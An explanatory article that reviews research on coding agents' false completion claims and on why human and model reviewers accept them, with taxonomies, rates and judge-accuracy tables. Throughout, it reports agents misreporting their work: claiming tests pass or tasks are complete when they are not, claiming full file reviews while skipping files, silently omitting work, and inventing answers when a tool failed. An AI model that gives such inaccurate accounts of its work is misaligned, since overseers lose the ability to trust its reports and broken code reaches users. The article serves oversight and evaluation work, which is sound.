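# Reviewer acceptance of coding agents' unverified claims that tasks are complete

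## What a completion claim is and what accepting it involves

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and works through a software task over many steps. When it stops, it hands over the changed code and a work report, which is its own account of what it did and achieved. Completion claims are checkable statements in the report that something is done, works or passed, such as "the login bug is fixed" or "all 52 tests pass". A reviewer then decides whether to accept the work. The reviewer may be a person, another model, or an agent that coordinates other agents, and can either check a completion claim or believe it without checking.

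Believing a completion claim can go wrong in ordinary ways. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a session in which a developer wanted an agent to repair a program's database set-up because the program kept failing with errors about missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables and reported, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the developer objected. The routine discarded every SQL statement because each chunk of SQL began with a comment, so it could finish without creating any tables.

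The agent had made the edit, and a reviewer who read the changed lines would have found the new calls and a plausible explanation for them. But the agent had not checked whether the tables existed, and the developer found out by restarting. The case comes from SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents in public repositories. For this part of their study, Yang and colleagues used only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, so false claims that nobody challenged were left out.

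### From request to merge

Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub, shows how delegated work proceeds. A developer gives the agent a task, often a written description of a bug. The agent works in its own temporary development environment where, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore the code, make changes and run automated tests. It makes the changes on a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version unchanged, and saves them as commits, which are recorded sets of changes, each with a short descriptive message.

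The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands on the computer and controls when its work ends. It may include a completion gate, a rule that stops the agent from finishing until some condition is met, such as having run the tests. Usually these are the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A test run ends with an exit code, a number that the program returns to whatever started it. The convention, which GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions* also follows, is 0 for success and any other number for failure.

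The run record is the log of the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. Research papers often call it the trajectory. GitHub keeps it as session logs and links to them in each of the agent's commit messages, so a reviewer can trace a changed line to the steps behind it. These logs include the model's running commentary as well as its tool use, and a reviewer has to keep the two apart because the commentary is still only what the agent claims.

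The developer, meanwhile, is usually doing something else. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) says that the agent works in the background and then requests a review. The request is normally a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Its page shows a description, the discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks and the diff, a line-by-line display of what changed. When an agent opens the pull request, it writes the commit messages and the description, which is a work report. The automated checks typically come from continuous integration, which GitHub's *Continuous integration* defines as the practice of committing code to a shared repository often, which makes it possible to build and test the code automatically at each commit.

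If the reviewer is satisfied and the required checks have passed, someone merges the pull request and the changes become part of the project. Accepting the work means allowing this merge. The claims in the report go through with the work, and whoever works on the code next may read them as a record of what has already been settled.

The first or only reviewer may be another model. Some harnesses use a critic, a separate model that starts in a fresh context, examines the work and returns findings for the agent to act on. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of directing such a critic. In task-first review, the critic bases its checks on the task requirements alone, while in claim-guided review it also uses the agent's assumptions and claims. In the database repair, a task-first critic would start from the developer's complaint and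 check whether the missing-table errors had gone. A claim-guided critic would also have the agent's explanation about initialisation calls, and might spend its effort checking whether those calls came early enough.

### Three questions about the same piece of work

A reviewer who wonders whether the work is "done" needs to ask separately whether the task succeeded, whether the agent's report is true, and whether the agent had evidence for what it said.

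Whether the task succeeded depends on the software, regardless of what the agent reported. Whether the report is true depends on its individual statements. The agent's evidence for the report is what the run record shows it had observed before writing. If an agent writes "all tests pass" without running the tests and turns out to be right, a reviewer who believed it was lucky and has learned nothing about whether to believe the next such claim.

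Yang and colleagues define a claim as unfaithful if applicable evidence in the run record contradicts it, or if it asserts more than the evidence establishes. They found at least one such claim in 162 of the 435 reports they sampled for a separate count. They note that a gap in support does not make a claim false, and they do not treat every unconfirmed statement as unfaithful. In one report, the agent stated that a standard installation command had generated a particular file. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally produces that file. That seems the right standard for a reviewer as well, since requiring separate confirmation of every side effect would make the claims that matter harder to notice.

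An experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how far the answers can diverge. Dhuri had four coding agents work through small repositories, with and without a one-page file of house rules, and scored them with hidden tests, which the agent can neither see nor edit while it works. Three of the agents scored about the same either way. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, did much worse with the file. In 11 of its 36 steps under the rules, it announced that the task was finished and every test had passed, although most of the hidden tests failed. The tests the agent had added did pass. It had treated a line in the rules file as a requirement, built something the task did not ask for, and written tests that matched its code. The same message therefore contained a true, well-supported claim that the tests passed and a claim that the task was complete, which was false by Dhuri's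 measure.

The qualification "by Dhuri's measure" is needed because the rules file and the tasks conflicted, and the hidden tests followed Dhuri's own reading of which should take precedence. The 11 steps also came from only four repositories, with a single run of each. The result still shows that success is always judged against somebody's reading of the requirements, and that a reviewer who adopts the agent's reading will reach the agent's conclusion about whether the task is complete.

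The table sorts cases by the outcome of the task and the accuracy of the report. The examples are invented, and in each one a coding agent is asked to make an online shop charge a customer once, even if the customer clicks "Pay" twice.

| | Report accurate | Report inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeded** | "Fixed. A double click now produces one charge, and the checkout tests pass." Both statements are true. | The fix works. The agent adds that it tried the page in three browsers, but the run record shows that it opened none. |
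| **Task failed** | "Not fixed. On a slow connection a double click still produces two charges." It does. | "Fixed. A double click now produces one charge, and the checkout tests pass." The tests pass, but on a slow connection the customer still pays twice. |

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls a failed task a false success if the agent reports it as completed, and an honest failure if the agent acknowledges the failure. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer about a refund to their card, but the database has no record of one. A crash or a refusal would have alerted somebody. In the invented example, the agent reports the false success and the real success in exactly the same words, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart however closely they read the report.

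An inaccurate report on successful work may well be harmless for the merge decision, but it can cause trouble later if someone skips browser testing because the report listed it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) designed their measure in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* to catch such reports. They count a final response as overclaiming when the agent claims an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts, such as saying it read a file it never opened, whether or not the task succeeded. Advani's false successes can only occur among failed tasks, and Yang and colleagues count reports with at least one unfaithful claim. Because these measures count different things, we can learn little about which agents are more honest by comparing their rates.

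Real reports contain many claims. In the cases that Yang and colleagues collected, unfaithful claims often appeared alongside genuine edits and passing checks, so reviewers need to accept or reject each claim separately.

### False without being a lie

Some of these cases involve misread output rather than dishonesty. In one session from the Yang collection, the agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and filtered its output down to a summary line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent misread this as a pass and reported "All clean." From this line, the agent could tell only that a check had run. Biome can print it alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed, and a later check did find a formatting error.

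In another case, the agent read the output correctly but inferred too much from it. It had rebuilt a plugin that hung when its host program started, and it tested the plugin with a mock client in place of the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it immediately, but the plugin still hung.

A false completion claim may also be less innocent than a mistake. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Ryan Greenblatt, who describes frontier agents overselling incomplete work in pursuit of "apparent success", and other work suggesting that training by reward can make models favour finishing a task over honesty. An agent with that tendency would write the same claim as one that had misread a log.

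It is hard to tell these causes apart from outside. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that agents repeatedly claimed completion when the work was partial or unverified. In 48% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, the cause was not clear from the log. That figure is itself uncertain, because a language model assigned the causes and matched the experts' agreed labels in only 72% of a test sample. Neither Dhuri nor Smyth and colleagues include intent in their measures.

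A reviewer can do the same, because the defect and the check that would find it are the same whether the agent misread its work or oversold it. The cause matters a great deal to people who train models, since misreading and overselling presumably call for different remedies. But a reviewer doesn't need to know the agent's motives to assess a pull request, and an agent's evident good faith is no reason to skip the check.

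### What counts as an independent check

A check is independent when it rests on evidence that the agent did not write and could not alter. The restart in the database case was an independent check because the errors came from the running program, and nothing in the agent's report could change them. Relying on the sentence "all tests pass" is not an independent check, because the agent wrote the sentence and could have altered it.

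Much of what a reviewer sees falls between these. The agent does not write the tool output in the run record, but it does choose the command, and in the Biome case the command removed the part of the output that mattered. Tests that the agent added can pass and still repeat its misunderstanding, as they did for Codex CLI. The project's older tests are better evidence if the agent did not edit them. A diff is good evidence of what the agent changed, but poor evidence of what the change achieves.

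Benchmark designers need checks that are independent of the agent, because their scores depend on them. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, lets the agent inspect its code and run its own checks but keeps the hidden test suites and reference solutions private. Dhuri based every verdict on records outside the agent's reach, including hidden tests and a log of requests to a mock service, and treated the agent's words as claims to test. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on the logic of computer games, applied the same rule to its own construction. It instructed a review agent to rerun the pipeline for every figure instead of trusting reported readings, because reported and measured readings had disagreed more than once during the project. The review agent only makes recommendations, and a human reviewer decides.

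A critic can supply an independent check, but not if it reads only the work report, because the reviewer then gets a second opinion on the same words and no new evidence. The critics that Zhang and colleagues tested could run their own checks in the agent's workspace but were not permitted to modify the deliverable. Their findings could therefore rest on commands that the agent had not chosen. Because they shared the agent's workspace, anything it had left there, such as a running service or a changed setting, was also present during the critics' checks.

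Accepting or rejecting agents' work, or designing the review, has a natural order. The first step is to learn which false claims occur and how often, so the reviewer knows where to look. The second is to learn the reviewer's own weaknesses, whether the reviewer is a person or a model, because the review has to guard against them. The third is to set up the review, which mostly means deciding what the reviewer sees and when. The reviewer then checks each claim against the run record and by running things again. The last step is to make acceptance depend on the check, because a reviewer in a hurry will otherwise skip it.

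## The kinds of false completion claim and how often they occur

Yang and colleagues built a taxonomy from claims that agents took back after a developer objected. They drew 395 such claims from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. The taxonomy covers 339 of these claims, from 258 cases, and leaves out 56 because the logs did not show what state the work had been in. Two authors coded the claims independently, and their agreement averaged 0.757 across the subtypes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

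The study also compared each claim with the run record, so the classification does not rest on the agent's admission alone. The counts below cover only the false claims that users caught, and the rest may be distributed differently. A developer readily notices that a feature still fails, but has less reason to notice that the agent miscounted some files or guessed at a cause.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong |
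|---|---|---|---|
| **Overstated task success** (235 claims, 69.3%) | Overstated completeness | 110 | The agent says the whole job is done, but a required part is missing. |
| | Overstated condition handling | 71 | The promised behaviour fails in a situation that the claim covers. |
| | Intermediate result as proof | 56 | The agent infers a working feature from an edit or a limited check. |
| **Misreported observations** (45 claims, 13.3%) | Check outcomes | 21 | The output of the check does not support the stated verdict. |
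| | Action history | 13 | The agent misstates whether or when it did something, or what that changed. |
| | Quantities | 11 | A reported number conflicts with the record or goes beyond it. |
| **Faulty technical explanations** (42 claims, 12.4%) | Unsupported causes | 25 | The agent presents a guess about a cause as established. |
| | Incorrect rules | 17 | The agent states a rule about how a tool behaves, and the rule is wrong. |
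| **Misattributed evidence** (28 claims, 8.3%) | Wrong object | 13 | The agent credits work on one feature or service to another. |
| | Wrong version | 12 | The agent credits a result from one version of the work to another. |
| | Wrong source | 3 | The agent misstates where some information came from. |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong under several headings.

### Overstated task success

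In one session, the agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." But the pull request took its code from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

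Anyone who looked at the latest commit on the pull request would have seen this mistake at once. Tests could not have revealed it, because they check only the code, and the code was fine.

Missing parts also go unnoticed when the agent has changed something with the right name. Another developer wanted a dropdown for choosing domains on a web page. The agent updated the page's form component and the server code behind it, got a successful build, and announced, "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries inline still used plain text boxes. The build didn't catch this because the code also compiles with the old text boxes.

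When a claim about a condition is false, the cause tends to be an early exit or a setting elsewhere in the program. One task required a database to have the same indexes whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. The agent wrote the code, two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported all tasks complete. But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code returned before creating the indexes. In another session, a search page showed too few results, so the agent raised the service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh to see all the serious findings. The page requested 100 results every time, so the new default never applied.

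The database repair and the hanging plugin described earlier both belong to the subtype in which the agent treats an intermediate result as proof of completion. In both cases, the agent had not observed the later result that the user cared about.

### Evidence that belongs to something else

An agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started, so the health result was accurate only for the version without the fix.

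In a similar mix-up, the agent pushed a fix to a release procedure and said it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. The fix was on the branch but not in the merged code, so anyone who checked only the branch name would have agreed with the agent.

A change to the wrong part of a program can be just as hard to spot when that part resembles the right one. One user wanted the model selection card to show the reason for an error without the user having to hover over it. The agent changed a similar list on the settings page instead and reported that it had changed the card. A reviewer reading the diff would have seen sensible code that made the reported change, but in a different part of the interface.

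These errors make up only 8.3% of the collection, but I expect them to matter more than that share suggests in deployment, where several versions of the same software exist at once and a result is of little use unless you know which version it describes.

### Observations and explanations

The "All clean" report is a misreported check outcome, which the agent based on one surviving line of Biome's output. Alongside it, the agent correctly reported that the build and the check of the program's translations had succeeded. A reviewer who had confirmed those two reports would have had some reason to trust the third.

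Wrong counts are less harmful. After creating four new to-do files, an agent reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory held only 10. The files existed and the agent had committed them, so the developer lost little beyond the time it took to ask. In a case closer to invention, an agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, the small explanation that appears when a mouse hovers over a button. For one of the buttons, it had imported the tooltip code but never displayed the tooltip.

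A report can mislead a reviewer with a faulty explanation even when every action it describes took place. In a desktop application that played no sound, audio went through several processing steps before a final component turned it into a stream for the player. An assessment the agent had delegated suggested that this component *might* not be receiving audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data" and that this caused the complete silence. Nothing the agent had observed singled out that component. The agent wrote a replacement that built successfully, but the build didn't show why there had been no sound. A later version that bypassed the wider processing chain worked but still did not isolate the cause.

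A reviewer might let such a sentence pass because it is part of the explanation, not the code being merged. This causes trouble later when someone debugging another audio fault rules out the rest of the chain because an old report already identified a cause.

### Real work behind the false claims

Most of these cases contain real edits and real checks. Misreported action history, the subtype closest to outright invention, accounts for 13 of the 339 claims, and it includes cases in which the agent did act but misdescribed what the action changed. A reviewer who looks for signs that the agent worked will usually find them, so it is more useful to ask whether the edits or checks relate to the particular claim.

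The collection may understate invented actions, however, because a user can see that a page still has text boxes but can hardly tell that the agent never opened a file it says it read. Smyth and colleagues looked for invented actions in tool logs instead of complaints. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit, a release check and a set of mathematical proofs to vet. The files for each job fitted within every model's context window, so the agents didn't have to skip any for lack of room.

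In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 409 of those runs, or 35.9% of the total, it explicitly claimed a complete review. The measure is lenient, since a file counted as touched if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Agents that made false claims missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

In another 213 runs, the agent misled the user without making a false statement, by leaving files out and not mentioning it. Claude Opus 5 never did this, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 100 runs. Grok 4.6 made that false claim in only 8 runs but left files out silently in 54. Grok looks far more honest if only false statements count, but with silent omissions included, it misled the user in 62 of its 82 incomplete runs, compared with 36 of 61 for Opus. A reviewer can therefore check every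 sentence of a report and still not notice that files were left out.

### How many work reports contain an unfaithful claim

To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions from SWE-chat, because every case in the collection of 339 claims contains an unfaithful one. They took one work report from each session that had one, and 435 remained after they removed reports that were outside the study's scope or too unclear to classify. One author labeled each report by comparing it with the preceding conversation and tool outputs, and another verified the labels.

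In this sample, 162 reports (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Since most had more than one, a reviewer who finds an unfaithful claim should keep looking for others.

The rate for individual claims is lower. A later test of an automated detector used 409 of these reports, which contained 2,356 claims that could be settled either way, nearly six per report. The detector's published error rates imply that about one in five of those claims was unfaithful. Most claims in a typical report are therefore supported, which is partly why the unsupported ones are hard to spot.

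The figure of 37.24% has a margin of about four and a half points either way from chance alone, and there are larger uncertainties in how the sample came about:

- The developers in SWE-chat chose to log their sessions, which makes them early adopters, and company codebases are absent.
- Sessions whose output the developer abandoned may leave no log, so the worst failures may be missing.
- The sample took one report per session, so a report from a long session with many reports had a smaller chance of selection.
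- Some claims remained unresolved and the annotators may have overlooked others. Reports with only such claims stayed in the total as if they had no problem, which pushes the rate down.
- The sessions date from January to April 2026, and Tang and colleagues report that Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat. The rate says little about other companies' models, or about models released since.

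The paper presents the figure as a property of the sampled reports and does not extend it to SWE-chat as a whole. It is still a reasonable starting estimate for a reviewer. Even if the rate in another setting were half as high, nearly one report in five would contain something the record does not support, and checking only the reports that look suspicious would be a poor rule.

### What happens after a challenge

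Yang and colleagues also traced 286 of the admitted cases from the disputed report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. The medians were 3 further messages from the user, 19 further tool calls by the agent, and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.29 messages and 12.71 minutes. One case in ten took more than about half an hour of agent time.

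The pull request that never received its code is an example of how this time is spent. After the developer objected, the agent inspected the branch settings and pushed again under the name it expected, but this changed nothing. It eventually found it had been pushing to the wrong repository, so it added the contributor's fork and pushed there. A last check confirmed that the pull request now contained the commit and could be merged.

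Only part of this is due to the false report. The code had to reach the fork in any case, and an agent that had written "I pushed a branch but have not confirmed that the pull request picked it up" would have needed some of the same steps. There is no comparison group of honest reports about equally broken work. On the other hand, the timings leave out the time between the agent's answer and the user's next message, when the developer reads, restarts the program and works out what went wrong. I would guess that this is the larger burden for most teams.

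Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages sampled from other sessions. Excluding the first challenge, the share was 30.71%. But repeated software failures would make developers unhappy whatever the agent reported, and the comparison messages did not come from equally troubled sessions.

All of these harms came from false claims that somebody caught. When nobody catches a false claim, the harm falls on whoever later relies on the missing index or the unfixed service, after the session log has ended.

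### Other counts of false reporting

Tang and colleagues studied a much larger and older set of sessions than the Yang sample, going back to September 2024. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer pushed back against what the agent had done, and a second pass discarded almost half of the candidates for lack of evidence. Of the 16,118 remaining episodes, 22.58%, or roughly 3,640, involved inaccurate self-reporting. The study covered 20,574 sessions, so at most about 18% of sessions contained such an episode, and fewer if some contained several.

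In one example, a developer who had already become careful asked the agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent made a second, more detailed completion claim, saying that all ten items were in place and the whole chain of functions was complete. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, they got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

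Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of misalignment episodes over time, but this does not show that agents became less honest. The overall rate of misalignment per developer message fell, so the rate of inaccurate self-reporting could have stayed constant or even fallen. The growing share may also partly reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which were more common late in the period and had a higher share (26.66%) than code editor sessions (20.36%). Within each session type, the share still rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

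Other researchers reviewed 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from their own use of coding agents, and found severe misrepresentation of success in 1.8% of them. A language model judged the sessions using a detailed rubric. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as an untested change going live under a report that it worked. Honest misreadings did not count. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a developer about design choices, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time and saved the results in a file of settled decisions for later agents to follow. Another agent oversold its work, but not severely, when it listed a menu link as "Verified working" without having seen the page, which was behind a login.

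For their benchmark *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, and then checked the final reports against the coding agents' own records. Of 61 reports, 9 contained claims that the records contradicted, and all 9 asserted completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted.

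Several of the nine claims concerned code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 said that a web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the agent had scored 5 out of 100 on both practice cases, and the evaluation had found no matching citations.

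A reviewer can reasonably be less suspicious of an admission of failure than of a claim of success. The difference between 0 of 21 and 9 of 40 is unlikely to be chance alone, although with so few reports the true rate among those admitting failure could still be as high as about 13%. The difference also makes sense, since an agent that says it failed has little left to exaggerate. But an admission covers only the gap it names. If an agent says it could not test the payment page, that gives the reviewer no reason to believe what it says about the login page.

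Wang and colleagues also found that a builder could truthfully report a high practice score and still deliver an agent that hardly worked. In eleven runs that ended with practice scores of 90 or more, the delivered agents averaged 9.9 on hidden cases that the builder had never seen. The researchers did not count a report as contradicted merely because the agent failed on those cases.

Model developers now look for the same behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (published reports on a model's testing) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, to which it delegates work, without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues cite the cards as evidence that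 the companies audit for this behaviour but give no rates from them, so the cards cannot be compared with the other counts.

### Why the rates differ

The published figures run from under 2% to over 37%, and much of the spread comes from what each group set out to count.

| Source | What counts | Out of what | Threshold | Who labels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A report with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports, one per session | The record contradicts the claim or supports less than it asserts; minor claims count | One author, with another verifying | 37.24% |
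| Smyth and colleagues | A run with an explicit false claim of a complete review | 1,140 runs of file-review tasks | The agent claimed to have read a file and saw no line unique to it | A language model, using coverage computed from the logs | 35.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | An episode of inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 episodes of misalignment | The developer objected in the log | A language model, which experts checked on samples | 22.58% |
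| Wang and colleagues | A final report that the record contradicts | 61 final reports on building or improving agents | Contradiction only; a lack of support is not enough | AI-assisted labels that the authors reviewed | 14.8% |
| Review of 8,600 sessions | A session with severe overselling | 8,600 sessions | Blatant conduct or serious consequences; honest mistakes do not count | A language model with a rubric | 1.8% |

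The top two rates are close by coincidence. One covers every kind of false claim in ordinary work, and the other covers a single kind in tasks that make it tempting. The single-kind rate matters more to a team that uses agents mainly to audit large sets of files.

The gap between 37.24% and 1.8% is the most likely to cause arguments, because someone can cite the larger figure to play the problem up or the smaller one to play it down. Both counts draw on SWE-chat, so differences in the sessions explain little of the gap. The units also differ, but that should narrow the gap if anything, since a session can contain many reports and has more chances to include a bad one. Most of the difference must come from the threshold for what counts as a false claim. The "All clean" report would count in the first figure but not the second, because the agent had misread a real line of output. The larger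 figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to merge, since the formatting error is there whether the agent misread the output or made it up. The smaller figure is closer to what a security team would want to know about agents that fabricate results or put live systems at risk.

The Tang and Yang rates are not independent enough to confirm each other. The taxonomy was built from Tang and colleagues' annotations, so any gaps in how they identified misreporting carry over, including the reliance on a developer to object. The 37.24% rate comes from a new sample with its own labels, but that sample is also from SWE-chat, which supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Evidence about false reports in real development work therefore comes largely from one collection of volunteers' logs, mostly of one company's models. The problem also appears in the two benchmarks,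 which include models from several companies, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. However, researchers chose the benchmark tasks, and the resulting rates do not carry over to a working team's pull requests.

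## Why language-model reviewers accept the summary

A team with more work reports than people to check them may have another model, called a judge, do the first review. The judge reads all or part of the run record and decides whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested how well judges catch false successes, mostly on customer-service work and not on coding.

### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

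The larger of Advani's two collections holds 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced the runs. After each conversation, a program compares the final state of the simulated system with the state the task required. The states did not match in 1,730 runs.

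Advani sorted these failures by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A manual check agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of 200 labelled runs, but it left out the ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of all failures.

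The other collection comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, music, shopping and payment apps. These runs are much older and come from models such as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They are easier to label because the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Advani kept the 1,879 failed runs in which an agent wrote either word, and dropped two agent designs that never write "fail".

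| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | None |

These figures are shares of failures, but a reviewer looking at a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. The AppWorld agents wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times, or 71%. On tau2-bench there were 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so about 7% of claims were false if every successful run also ended with a claim of success. The AppWorld agents are older and failed far more often, so their 71% is not a good estimate of the current rate.

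The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. On tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned about why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. A judge that read this reasoning would have seen a longer argument for the same false conclusion.

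### How well judges separate false success from real success

Advani gave 295 of the tau2-bench runs to five judges. Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that answer, and Advani combined the two into a failure score. The main comparison was between about 95 false successes and about 105 real successes.

AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

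| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| The run without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| The run without any agent prose | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| The full run and a five-point checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
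| The full run and an instruction to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| The full run and the task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | Not tested | Not tested |

No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, had the highest score in every row, but even at its best it would have put more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Most differences between the rows are too small to interpret, because with about a hundred runs on each side, chance could move a score by roughly 0.08 in either direction.

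Prompting the judges to take more care had no visible effect. The checklist included verifying that every required tool call had succeeded, but the average score across judges stayed at 0.53, and with turn-by-turn review it was 0.52. A warning that agents sometimes claim completion without having done the work did not raise any score above 0.65 either.

Making a judge with an AUROC near 0.5 stricter would not help, because AUROC does not depend on the pass/fail threshold. The judge would reject more false successes, but it would also reject real ones at almost the same rate.

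One published figure makes the judges look worse than they were. If people re-examined the tenth of runs that the best judge rated most suspicious, they would find only 13% of the false successes. But nearly half of the runs in that test were false successes, so even a perfect judge's most suspicious tenth could have included only about a fifth of them.

The best AppWorld score, 0.54, is also easy to misread, because it cannot show that a judge missed the failures. Three judges read lists of the agent's calls to the apps, and the score measured how well they separated false successes from honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would have given them the same verdict and scored about 0.5.

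The scores far below 0.5 are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 from the list of calls alone, 0.289 with the task description added, and 0.274 with a reminder that calls which only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change. It rated the false successes as more complete than the honest failures, and did so more strongly with the extra information. Advani suggests that judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion. The call counts only partly support this, since on the easiest tasks the false successes were shorter, averaging 23 calls compared with 37 for the honest failures.

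### Whether confident wording is the cause

Advani hypothesizes that judges on tau2-bench treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, whether or not the task succeeded. Comparing false successes with honest failures supports this. AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, so judges usually found the honest failure more suspicious. Three of the judges gave runs with confident phrases failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

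That gap does not show that the agent's words swayed the judges. An agent that writes "I'm unable to process this refund" has given the judge the right answer, so even a judge that ignored tone would catch more honest failures than false successes. The 25 combinations also include the prompt without any agent prose. Judges given that prompt still favoured the false successes, so the actions and tool outputs must explain some of the difference. For instance, a call that hands the customer to a human would reveal an honest failure.

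The better evidence comes from a small experiment in the paper's appendix, in which GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to sound like successes and left the rest of each run unchanged. In one rewrite, a refund that needed manual approval became a refund that the company had already processed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 runs (24%). Only the wording had changed, so wording can mislead a judge. Each judge kept its verdict in the other 34 runs, perhaps because the agent had admitted the problem earlier in the conversation.

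Judges' trust in the agent's words is not the whole cause, because removing those words helped little on average. Without the closing message, four of the five judges improved, but the average rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. Without any agent prose, the average was 0.54, and two judges did worse than with the full run. Hiding the work report from a judge removes one source of error, but on these figures the judge would still hardly be able to tell a false success from a real one.

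### Evidence that judges cannot see or fail to follow

These judges could only read, so none of them could query the system's state to check whether a booking existed. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues more generally that a judge confined to the text it receives cannot settle a claim about files, database records or execution results outside that text.

Advani disagrees that the judges lacked information, and concludes that they failed to use what they had. The argument rests on the task specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken, so a judge could in principle have checked them against the log. Advani's comparison shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 moving from 0.640 to 0.632 with the specification, but the 0.640 came from the prompt without the closing message. The specification was added to the full run, where the same judge had scored 0.576, so it may have helped slightly.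 Even so, 0.632 is a poor score for a judge that has a list of the right actions.

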